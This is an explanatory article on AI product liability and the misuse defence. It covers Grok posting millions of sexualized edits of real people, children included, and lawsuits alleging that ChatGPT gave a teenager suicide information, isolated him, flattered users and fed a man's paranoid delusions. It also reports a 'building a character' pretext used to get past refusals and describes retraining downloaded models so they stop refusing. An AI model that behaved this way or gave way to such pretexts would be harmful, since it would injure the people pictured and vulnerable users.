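People who ask an image generator to undress a stranger do so deliberately, and the person they harm is someone else. In late December 2025, many of them discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would do it. Anyone could reply to a photo on the social network X and ask Grok's account to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

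xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualization of children. It also banned violating someone's privacy. It didn't specifically mention undressing people, and a user could have argued that a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't pornographic. Sexualized pictures of children clearly broke the rule.

The product encouraged users to read the rules more loosely. In mid-2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to its image generator. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok then posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

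Three groups counted the images independently. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images without filtering by content and had a Google model describe each one. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample and counted people in sexual positions, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

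| Who counted | Images examined | Dates of the images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed someone in minimal attire |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children |

The results differ mostly because the groups counted different things. The Times' share, applied to all the images Grok posted, gives at least 1.8 million, and CCDH's gives about three million. None of the groups could tell whether the people pictured had consented. Some users edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did, and a few images may not have shown real people. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of the replies calling on Grok, for any purpose, were under someone else's post.

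CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone, before allowing for mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud's collection contained 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Several of the others he describes began with a teenager who posted her own photo and asked Grok for something harmless, such as showing her as a ballerina. Other users then asked Grok to sexualize the photo, so these teenagers were not protected by following the rules themselves.

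### Blaming users, and then changing the product

Musk first responded by threatening users, writing on January 3 that "anyone using Grok to make illegal content will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X's safety account also warned of suspensions and legal action. X did suspend some accounts.

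It is fair to hold these users responsible. They chose to make the requests, often about a stranger who could see the result, and a company that never punished anyone would invite more of them. But xAI also controlled whether Grok complied. The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's collection came from about 8,500 people, so banning a few determined abusers would not have been enough.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that users got the images from Grok with simple, direct requests and didn't need to get around any safeguards. On January 14, Musk blamed "adversarial hacking of Grok", according to Lawfare. That may describe some cases, but it doesn't fit most of the evidence.

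Fortune (2026) reported that on January 6, three days after Musk's warning, users could still get Grok to put a woman in a transparent bikini. On January 8 or 9, X limited image generation on Grok's account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell significantly. On January 14, the company announced a technical block on editing real people into revealing clothes. The block also applied to subscribers, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

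AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half in late December to below 10% on January 13 and 14. This is good evidence that a company can reduce misuse quickly, but it doesn't show which measure reduced it most. The final block was announced only as the second measurement ended, so earlier changes probably caused much of the fall. Subscribers may also request different images than other users do, and some people may have lost interest or become nervous as governments began to investigate.

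Some of the misuse may have moved to Grok's own app and website, which the new limits didn't cover. AI Forensics found far more explicit material there, including full nudity, and could still generate sexualized images of people on January 20. On X, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Removal was also incomplete, with 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample still accessible on January 15, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

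The company has since made its written rule clearer. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect in August under the company's new name, bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". But the numbers had already fallen in January, when the company changed what Grok would do, and the EU has since banned apps that make such images.

xAI could have foreseen the kind of misuse, if not the scale. People had used AI to make sexual images of real people for years, and one website devoted to it hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Users were also asking Grok to put women in bikinis well before Musk's post, and the requests increased throughout December. A company that adds a mode for adult content and lets strangers edit each other's photos in public should expect some of them to combine the two.

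### Models that anyone can download

xAI could change Grok for every user at once because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer that releases a model's weights for download can't do that. It has no accounts to close, and people who already have a copy can ignore an update. What remains is the license, which may ban certain uses and require anyone who passes the model on to include the same bans.

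License restrictions can easily be lost as a model passes from one developer to another. One person downloads a model and retrains it for a special purpose, a second combines it with another model, and a third builds an app with the result. If each of them keeps the original restrictions 80% of the time (an invented figure), the restrictions reach the finished app only about half the time. Even the original download may not mention the restrictions, as with Alibaba's Qwen models.

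The person who builds the app may therefore break a rule without having seen it, and so may the people who use it. The developer can partly fix this with little effort by putting the restrictions in the model card and the license, and sites like Hugging Face can display them on modified versions. Better labels won't stop someone who wants to make abusive images, and that person can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses. To guard against these users, the developer has to limit the model's abilities before release, for example by leaving sexual images out of the training data, and test whether those limits hold after someone tries to retrain it.

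## When does American law excuse a maker because its product was misused?

Musk first responded to the Grok images by blaming the people who requested them. Lawyers call this argument the misuse defense when a company makes it in an American injury lawsuit. It generally defeats a claim only if the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen the misuse. If the company could have foreseen it, the injured person can usually still sue, but in many states a careless user will get less money, and in some a user who was mostly to blame will get nothing.

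### What an injured person has to prove

Product liability is mostly state law, and judges made much of it case by case. An injured person can usually sue for both negligence and strict liability. Negligence requires proof that the maker didn't take reasonable care. Strict liability requires proof only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so even a careful maker can lose.

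A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even when it is built exactly as designed. Failure to warn means that the maker didn't give adequate instructions or warnings about a risk. Telling users to check a chatbot's output may answer a failure-to-warn claim. It doesn't necessarily answer a design-defect claim, because the developer might have been able to build a chatbot that needed less checking.

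### From normal use to foreseeable misuse

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements. These become binding only when a court adopts them, as many courts have. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, helped spread strict liability across the country. Two of its official comments favored makers. Under comment h, a seller isn't liable for injuries from abnormal handling, such as knocking a bottle against a radiator to remove the cap. Under comment j, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and heed it, and a product that is safe if they do is not defective.

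Many AI safety claims rest on much the same assumption as comment j. If the law had gone no further than that comment, a developer could have dealt with almost any hazard by adding a sentence to its terms of use, however few users complied.

The Restatement (Third) of 1998 moved away from that position. Under its section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. Comment l adds that warnings are not a substitute for a reasonably safe design, because they may not reach users, who may also be inattentive or have too little motivation to follow them. If no safer design is reasonably available, an adequate warning is normally enough. Comment m, which the Judicial Council of California quoted in a 2011 draft of its jury instructions, also says makers need not guard against "every conceivable mode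 of use and abuse".

Some states don't follow the newer Restatement, and some courts still rely on comment j. Comment j can also help injured people, because some states use it to presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning if the maker had given one.

Evidence that people ignore warnings can help either side. In California, a maker isn't liable for a poor warning if a better one wouldn't have prevented the injury. A developer could therefore argue that the injured user never read any warnings. But that argument will make it harder for the developer to claim that warnings made a dangerous design safe.

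### California's misuse test

California judges use a standard instruction, CACI 1245, to explain the misuse defense to juries. The instruction, as reproduced in CLM's *California Product Liability Resources*, requires the maker to prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the maker's possession. The maker must also prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" to the maker, and therefore "should be considered as the sole cause" of the harm.

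It is much harder to show that a misuse was "highly extraordinary" than that it was "against the instructions". If four users in ten skip a check, skipping it is ordinary. The word "reasonably" means the test is what the maker should have expected, so a company can't win just by showing that nobody there had thought about the problem.

To be a complete defense, the misuse must also be the sole cause of the injury. If a design flaw contributed, the jury can still reduce the damages. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2009), jurors may treat misuse as part of the injured person's own fault if it was a substantial factor in the injury. Someone who suffers $1 million in losses and is 40% at fault would recover $600,000.

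The injured person first has to produce some evidence that they were using the product in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The maker then has to prove misuse. Mondaq's *Products Liability Update* (2012) describes a committee that struggled for years with inconsistent California cases about which side had to prove what. Makers sometimes win, as in *Perez v. VAS* (2010), where a California appeals court upheld a finding that a worker had misused an industrial machine so extremely that the misuse was the sole cause of his injury.

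The requirement that the product has left the maker's possession fits a saw better than a chatbot. When someone uses ChatGPT, the model stays on OpenAI's computers, and the company can change it quickly. Courts will probably decide that giving a user access to the service meets the requirement. But a developer that keeps control of its product has more chances to notice and stop misuse, which makes it harder to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

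Other states handle misuse differently. According to *Product Liability and Safety*, a defense lawyers' guide by Keenan, Graham and Berglund (2026), an injured person recovers no damages if unforeseeable misuse caused the injury. Colorado courts ask whether the misuse caused the injury rather than how much each side was to blame. According to *The Burden of Proving Misuse in Products Liability Cases*, Colorado law doesn't seem to have settled whether the maker must prove misuse or the injured person must disprove it.

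### A car crash at 100 miles per hour

General Motors once argued that collisions weren't part of a car's intended use. In 1964, a head-on collision drove the steering column of a Chevrolet Corvair into Erling Larsen's head. Larsen claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. GM replied that it had no duty to make a car safer in a collision, even if it could foresee one. A federal appeals court had accepted that argument in another case in 1966.

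In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit called GM's idea of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". It cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are eventually in an accident that injures or kills someone. The court agreed that GM didn't have to build an "accident-proof or fool-proof" car, but said it did have to take reasonable care to limit the harm from crashes it knew would happen. It let Larsen's claim go ahead without deciding whether the Corvair was defective. The court that had sided with GM in the earlier case abandoned its position in 1977.

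Unlike Larsen's lawyers, the family of Shelby Leleux had to excuse reckless driving. In 1976, after drinking all night, Leleux was driving his new Mercury Cougar at over 100 miles per hour on a Louisiana back road when the tread came off a tire. He died in the crash, and his passenger was badly hurt. Ford had sold the car with a 425-horsepower engine and Goodyear tires designed for a maximum safe speed of 85 miles per hour.

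Ford argued that driving at such a speed was misuse. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *LeBouef v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co* (1980), because Louisiana law then counted every reasonably foreseeable use as "normal use". The judges noted that Ford marketed the Cougar to young drivers and no doubt exploited the appeal of its power and speed, so Ford should have expected people to drive it fast. The trial judge found that Leleux's speeding had contributed to the accident but didn't prevent his mother from recovering damages.

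Ford had warned in the owner's manual that continuous driving above 90 required "high-speed-capability tires", but it hadn't said whether the car's own tires qualified. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana (1978) had found this warning inadequate, particularly since Leleux drove that fast for only a few minutes. Ford also argued that the danger was obvious to Leleux, an amateur stock car racer. The appeals judges replied that he would have known the general dangers of speed, but not that the tread might come off. The warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" also describes only a general danger.

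In 1988, Louisiana made its law more favorable to makers by requiring an injured person to show that the injury came from a "reasonably anticipated use" of the product. That standard covers fewer kinds of misuse than the earlier one. In *Kampen v. American Isuzu Motors*, a man got under a car held up only by its factory jack, which the manual warned drivers never to do, and the jack collapsed. The Fifth Circuit ruled for Isuzu in 1998, so a clear warning against a specific act can now protect a maker in Louisiana much more than the vague one in the Cougar manual did.

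### Cologne on a candle

Whether a misuse is foreseeable depends heavily on how broadly someone describes it. In *Moran v. Faberge*, decided by the Maryland Court of Appeals in 1975, a teenage girl tried to scent a lit candle by pouring cologne just below the flame, and a burst of fire burned another teenager, Nancy Moran. The cologne was about 82% alcohol, its vapor could catch fire at roughly room temperature, and the bottle carried no warning.

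Fabergé probably could not have been expected to foresee that someone would pour its cologne on a candle, and two lower courts ruled for the company on roughly that basis. The high court asked instead whether Fabergé should have expected its cologne to come near a flame in somebody's home. Two Fabergé officials had testified that the company did foresee danger near a flame. The court restored the jury's award of $27,000 to Moran, plus her father's medical costs. It also noted that a warning would have cost little more than some extra printing.

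The one dissenting judge accepted the general rules on warnings but emphasized that they cover harm from using a product in the way its maker supplied it to be used.

Judges have made some odd distinctions between foreseeable and unforeseeable misuse. The Maryland court listed decisions in which a jury could find it foreseeable that a baby would drink furniture polish, or that paint would splash into a worker's eye. In another case, judges had ruled that nobody could have foreseen a housewife splashing cleaning fluid into her eye.

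How broadly a court describes the misuse will also matter for AI. xAI might not have expected a teenager's ballerina picture to attract sexual requests, but it had reason to expect requests for sexual pictures of real people. *Moran* supports using the broader description, at least when the maker knows of the danger and a precaution is inexpensive.

### When someone removes the guard

Courts are more likely to excuse a maker when a user or employer disables a safety device. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a 17-year-old factory worker in New York injured his hand in a plastic-molding machine. Reed-Prentice had fitted the machine with a safety gate, but the worker's employer had cut a hole in it to suit its production process. There was evidence that Reed-Prentice knew or should have known what the employer was doing. New York's highest court still held that the maker wasn't responsible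 for the altered design, even if the alteration was foreseeable.

This differs sharply from California's approach, in which foreseeability is central. New York's judges worried that makers would otherwise have to police every customer's factory for as long as a machine was in use. They later softened the rule. In 1986 they declined to apply *Robinson* to a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because the maker might have deliberately designed it to be used without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder with its guard removed, they held that a maker may still have to warn about a foreseeable alteration.

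In *Hood v. Ryobi* (1999), Wilson Hood took the blade guards off a power saw he had bought because they kept the blade from passing all the way through a piece of wood, and he left them off. About 20 minutes later the blade flew off, partly severing his thumb and cutting his leg. Ryobi had warned against using the saw without its guards. Hood said he thought the guards only stopped people from touching the blade, and that nobody had told him the blade might come off.

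A federal appeals court applied Maryland law, as in Moran's case, but ruled for the maker. The judges thought a clear instruction to keep the guards on was enough, without a list of everything that might go wrong. In response to *Moran*'s point that printing a warning is cheap, they noted that longer labels can make people pay less attention to every warning. They also noted that Ryobi had sold thousands of these saws and that Hood had found only one similar accident, 15 years earlier.

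Retraining a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests is like cutting the hole in the safety gate in *Robinson*. In New York, a developer could argue that *Robinson* protects it even though it is well known that people do this. Switching off permission prompts in a coding agent is closer to the forklift case, because the developer provides the switch.

### Two tests for a bad design

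In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect. A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, called risk-benefit in California, courts compare the design's dangers with its benefits. Some states use only one test, and others combine them.

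Expectations are easiest to judge when the failure is simple. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, jurors may first have to decide whether ordinary people can form reasonable safety expectations about the product. Parents probably expect that a homework helper won't explain how to self-harm. It's less clear how often people expect a coding agent to misread the limits of its instructions. Advertising can raise expectations, as with the Cougar, and a developer could argue that its disclaimers lower them.

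CLM lists the factors that California jurors consider under the risk-utility test, including how serious and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Once an injured person shows that the design contributed substantially to the harm, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Restatement (Third) is less favorable to injured people, who generally have to identify a reasonable alternative design.

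The compliance rate can decide this comparison. Suppose the invented product from earlier, where 0.1% of checked uses and 2% of unchecked uses end in harm, is used a million times a year, and each harm costs $500. The developer could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that halves the harm from unchecked use. If everyone checked, the safeguard would prevent nothing. But if users check only 60% of the time, 400,000 unchecked uses cause 8,000 harms, and the safeguard prevents 4,000 of them, saving $2 million. The design without the safeguard therefore looks reasonable only if the jury assumes that users comply, rather than considering how often they actually do.

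### How usage data could become evidence

The judges in *Larsen* had to rely on general accident statistics. AI developers often have detailed records of how their products are used, and an injured person's lawyers can demand relevant internal records once a lawsuit begins.

Anthropic's study of permission prompts shows what such records could be used to prove. Most of the testers approved a dangerous command, so a developer of a similar agent would struggle to call careless approval "highly extraordinary". The automated check did far better, which suggests that a safer design was feasible. A competitor that still relied entirely on prompts might be in a weaker position, even if it had never run such a study. California courts hold makers to the knowledge of an expert in the field when judging their warnings, according to cases quoted in the Judicial Council of California's draft.

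Data can also help a developer by showing that hardly anyone uses a product in the way that caused an injury. Ryobi benefited because Hood found so few similar accidents. Or it might show that a proposed safeguard doesn't work. In Yan's experiment, for instance, people who saw fewer permission prompts didn't catch more of the agent's mistakes.

Some companies may decide it is legally safer not to measure misuse, or at least not to publish what they find. That would be bad for safety and would offer limited legal protection, since courts ask what a company should have foreseen. In *AI Product Liability* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates advises clients to document their testing and safety tradeoffs, arguing that these records let a company explain why its choices were reasonable at the time.

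Rules of evidence are meant to avoid punishing companies for fixing things. In federal court, an injured person can't use a change made after their injury to prove that the earlier design was defective. But if the company claims that the change wasn't feasible, the court may admit it as evidence that it was. California gives companies less protection in strict liability cases. A developer whose new safeguard cuts misuse within days, as X's changes to Grok appear to have done, would have trouble arguing that it could have done nothing sooner.

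### Who should bear the loss?

The economic case for holding makers responsible starts with who can prevent the harm most cheaply, the party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider". xAI could change Grok's behavior for everyone at once, while the people in the photos could do little except stop posting pictures of themselves. A maker also sees patterns across millions of users that no single user can see. It decides the default settings, how many prompts people face, and whether the advertising encourages them to relax. If it pays for none of the resulting harm, it has less reason to use that influence well.

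This argument is especially strong when the victim isn't the user, as with Nancy Moran, who didn't pour the cologne. A user who endangers only someone else has less reason to be careful, and often can't pay for the damage.

Holding makers liable for misuse probably does make users careless in some cases, which is a common objection to it, but money rarely makes up for a lost thumb, so people already have good reasons to avoid injuring themselves. Courts can preserve more of that incentive by reducing the damages careless users receive. They can also divide fault between the maker and a third party, as the jury did in the Autopilot case when it assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility. The incentive is weaker for financial losses, since a full refund might well make someone less careful with an agent that handles their money.

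Prices are a more serious concern. In the invented example, a checked use causes an average of 50 cents of harm and an unchecked use causes $10. If 60% of uses are checked, the average is $4.30. A maker that pays for all the harm and charges everyone the same price must add about $4.30 to each use, so careful users pay $3.80 per use to cover other people's carelessness. Some of them would reasonably prefer a cheaper product without that insurance.

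Makers can also withdraw useful products. In the mid-1980s, after a wave of lawsuits, several companies stopped making a combined childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. In 1986 Congress set up a compensation program outside the ordinary courts. An AI developer that feared lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse all questions about symptoms. This would protect some people from bad advice but hurt those who use a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor.

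Economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that for many widely sold products, market pressure and regulation already push makers toward safety, so liability may not be worth its large legal costs. Their argument is weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily compare how often chatbots cause harm, and developers disclose little about usage. Market pressure also does little to protect people who never chose the product.

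These arguments support making developers pay for foreseeable harm they could have prevented at a reasonable cost, but not for everything users do. Juries that apply the risk-utility test well roughly make this distinction.

### What is unsettled for AI

Courts haven't settled whether AI software is a product. Strict liability traditionally covers physical goods, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that the Restatement (Third) excludes services from its definition of a product, though its notes record that many commentators want courts to treat software as one. In *Garcia*, a federal court in Florida let a product claim against Character.AI proceed because it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its conversations. Other courts don't have to follow that decision.

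Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provides. The protection fits a social network better than a chatbot, because a chatbot generates its own answers. Grok is a harder case because the user supplies the photo and the request, although Grok still makes the picture.

Free speech raises a similar dispute. Developers often argue that a chatbot's answers are expression, so a lawsuit over them would punish speech. K&L Gates reports that injured people's lawyers respond by suing over safeguards, default settings and marketing instead of individual answers. According to a summary of Law360's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), the roles of Section 230 and the First Amendment are unsettled. The summary adds that claimants must prove causation and may need to show that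 a better design was feasible, which are substantial hurdles even if the speech arguments fail.

Contract terms probably protect developers least in cases of physical injury. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimers and liability caps don't block or limit a valid product claim by someone hurt by a new product. If courts treat ChatGPT as a product and follow that rule, OpenAI's cap of $100 or a year's payments wouldn't limit such a claim. Courts are more likely to enforce the cap if they treat ChatGPT as a service. In either case, a bystander usually hasn't agreed to the terms.

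Courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law, where liability caps and disclaimers often limit what a customer can recover. A customer whose AI agent deletes a database may therefore have a much weaker claim than someone who is physically injured, even if the safety claim was wrong about user behavior in the same way in both cases.

### The AI LEAD Act and state laws

Congress could settle some of these questions with the *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. A developer would be strictly liable for harm from a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

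Under the bill, an injured person claiming negligent design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Developers wouldn't have to warn adults about open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk isn't obvious to anyone under 18. The bill would also cover financial losses, and courts couldn't enforce waivers or unreasonable liability limits in the terms of use. These provisions would give injured people much more protection than they can count on now.

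The bill is less clear about users. Its definition of a "deployer" includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes. A deployer who intentionally misuses a system "contrary to its intended use" and harms someone would be liable as if they had developed it. This could give developers a reason to define intended use narrowly, to shift more of the blame to users, but doing so wouldn't remove their own liability for foreseeable misuse. Someone else's modification of the system also wouldn't excuse a developer from strict liability if the developer should have anticipated it, which makes the bill tougher on this point than *Robinson*.

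Hawley compared the bill, which would let victims sue AI companies, to the law on defective toys. "Why should AI be treated any differently?" he asked in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Opponents say unclear liability could deter startups, according to the UIC Law Library. The National Law Review points out that the bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which raises questions of fairness.

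Two more senators, Peter Welch and Angus King, joined as cosponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. In June, PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed the bill as in committee. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The bill would leave stronger state protections in place, and states have been much more active than Congress. They enacted about 100 AI measures in 2025 alone, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, though many of these don't concern injuries. California's AB 316 bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so misuse remains available as a defense. Another California law, SB 243, requires safeguards for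 companion chatbots, including a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. K&L Gates expects injured people's lawyers to cite such laws as evidence that a risk was foreseeable and a safeguard reasonable, even in cases the laws don't directly cover.

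## How is the misuse defence faring in the chatbot lawsuits?

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the first wrongful-death suit in the United States against an AI company over a chatbot, ended before any court reached the misuse defence. Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. She blamed the app's design for his death.

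In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case against Character.AI go ahead. The company had argued that its chatbot was a service and that its output was protected speech. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the judge treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims focused on specific design features. The judge also wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

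A judge at this stage assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the claim. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so Garcia never had to prove that the app was defective, and no jury considered how her son had used it.

The ruling still helps people who sue when a user has broken a condition of use. If a child gets into an app by giving a false age, the family can argue that the missing age check is a design flaw, even though the company can call the false age a breach of its terms. Keenan and colleagues say courts increasingly look at individual features in this way, including warnings, default settings and safeguards, instead of asking whether software in general is a product.

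### What Adam Raine's family alleges

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the case in which a developer has most openly blamed the user. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about his mental health, and that it gave him information about suicide methods. *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports their claim that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people close to him.

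The family's product claim uses the consumer-expectations test. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the family argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's count is less damning than it looks, because a message that refers someone to a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. OpenAI's systems also allegedly classed 377 messages as self-harm content. This may matter more in court, because it would mean that the software detected the danger while the conversations continued.

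### OpenAI's answer

In OpenAI's court response on November 25, 2025, its lawyers wrote that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to any harm (Booth, 2025, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*). Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* lists the conditions OpenAI cited: users under 18 need a parent's permission, nobody may use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and users shouldn't rely on it as a "sole source of truth". OpenAI also argued that Adam got around its safeguards, for example by saying he was "building a character".

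OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it, and that people he asked for help had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said it blamed Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

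OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them secret, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision on what to publish. A jury that reads the full transcripts may form a different impression than either side's excerpts give.

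Some of the conditions OpenAI cites help its case much more than others. The clause about a sole source of truth is the least relevant, because the alleged danger wasn't a factual error that Adam could have caught by checking another source. The age rule matters only if asking his parents would have changed what happened. Perhaps it would have, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it relied on a 16-year-old to ask. The claim that Adam deliberately got around the safeguards is more serious, because it concerns what he did to change ChatGPT's behaviour.

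### Was it foreseeable?

Under California's standard jury instruction on misuse, CACI 1245, a defendant must prove that the misuse was too extraordinary to foresee and was the sole cause of the harm. The family can readily argue that OpenAI foresaw the misuse, because it had banned the use of ChatGPT for self-harm and trained its models to refuse such requests. If its systems also flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, OpenAI had signs that he in particular was in danger.

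Some of the best-known evidence dates from months after Adam's death, so it can't show what OpenAI knew while he was alive. OpenAI made its statement about long conversations in August 2025 and gave its estimate of how many users show suicidal intent in October. The family would need internal records to show that OpenAI knew these things earlier, though the legal test also covers what it should have expected.

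OpenAI would do better to describe the misuse more narrowly, as a user repeatedly hiding his purpose to get answers that ChatGPT would otherwise refuse. Novelists write about suicide, and a chatbot that treated every fictional suicide as a real emergency would be much less useful to them. OpenAI can also say that it did more than put a warning in its terms. ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals during the conversations, which is much closer to the clear warning that protected the saw maker in *Hood v. Ryobi* than to a line under the chat box.

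But claiming that a request is for fiction is an obvious way to try to get past a refusal, so it would be hard to call highly extraordinary. A safeguard that fails whenever someone makes that claim depends on users being honest about their intentions, and a person in crisis may not be. Repeating a warning also has limited value if other replies undercut it. The family alleges that ChatGPT often gave no crisis resources. Even if each referral answered a different flagged message, 100 referrals would cover only about a quarter of the 377. That comparison is rough because the figures come from opposing sides and may count different things.

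OpenAI's stronger argument is probably about causation. Traditionally, courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and a death. Evidence that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT would support that argument, but it could also support the family's view that he was the kind of user OpenAI needed to protect.

OpenAI claims in its filing that Adam's misuse caused the harm "in whole or in part". Even if a jury finds that it was only part of the cause, the jury could still reduce the damages. California generally judges a minor's carefulness against that of a reasonably careful child of similar age and experience, so the reduction might be small. Defendants also tend to list every defense they might need in their first answer, so OpenAI may not make misuse its main argument at trial.

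### One proceeding for the California cases

*Raine* is now part of a larger group of cases, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Judge Stephen Murphy listed 12 cases in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (February 3, 2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported 13, and Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported 10. The count of 13 may include a case that Murphy left out because its lawyers hadn't shown that they gave proper notice.

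The petition had covered eight cases. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, two involved minors, Adam and a 17-year-old. Five concerned deaths, and the others alleged that ChatGPT had harmed people who survived.

The lawyers who asked for coordination mostly attack ChatGPT's design. They say OpenAI gave it a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, and a tendency to affirm users' emotions and prolong conversations. They also allege inadequate testing and a failure to warn. On this theory, a person who grows attached to ChatGPT and talks to it for hours is responding to its design, which makes it harder to call that use misuse.

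According to the petition, OpenAI was expected to raise the same defenses in all eight cases. An early ruling on misuse could therefore influence many of the others. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father and the plaintiff in another case opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a new judge took over. In the meantime, the order also barred further arguments about whether the complaints were legally sufficient.

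Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the coordinated cases. In July, lawyers told him that about two dozen lawsuits could grow to 50 or more, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the litigation could last for years. In August, Schulman approved the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated cases at 33 on December 1. No trial date or ruling on the misuse defense had been reported by then.

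### A murder, a suicide and two courts

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. According to the lawsuits, he had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, which reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. One case in the California group concerns Adams's death. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court (*Lyons v. OpenAI*).

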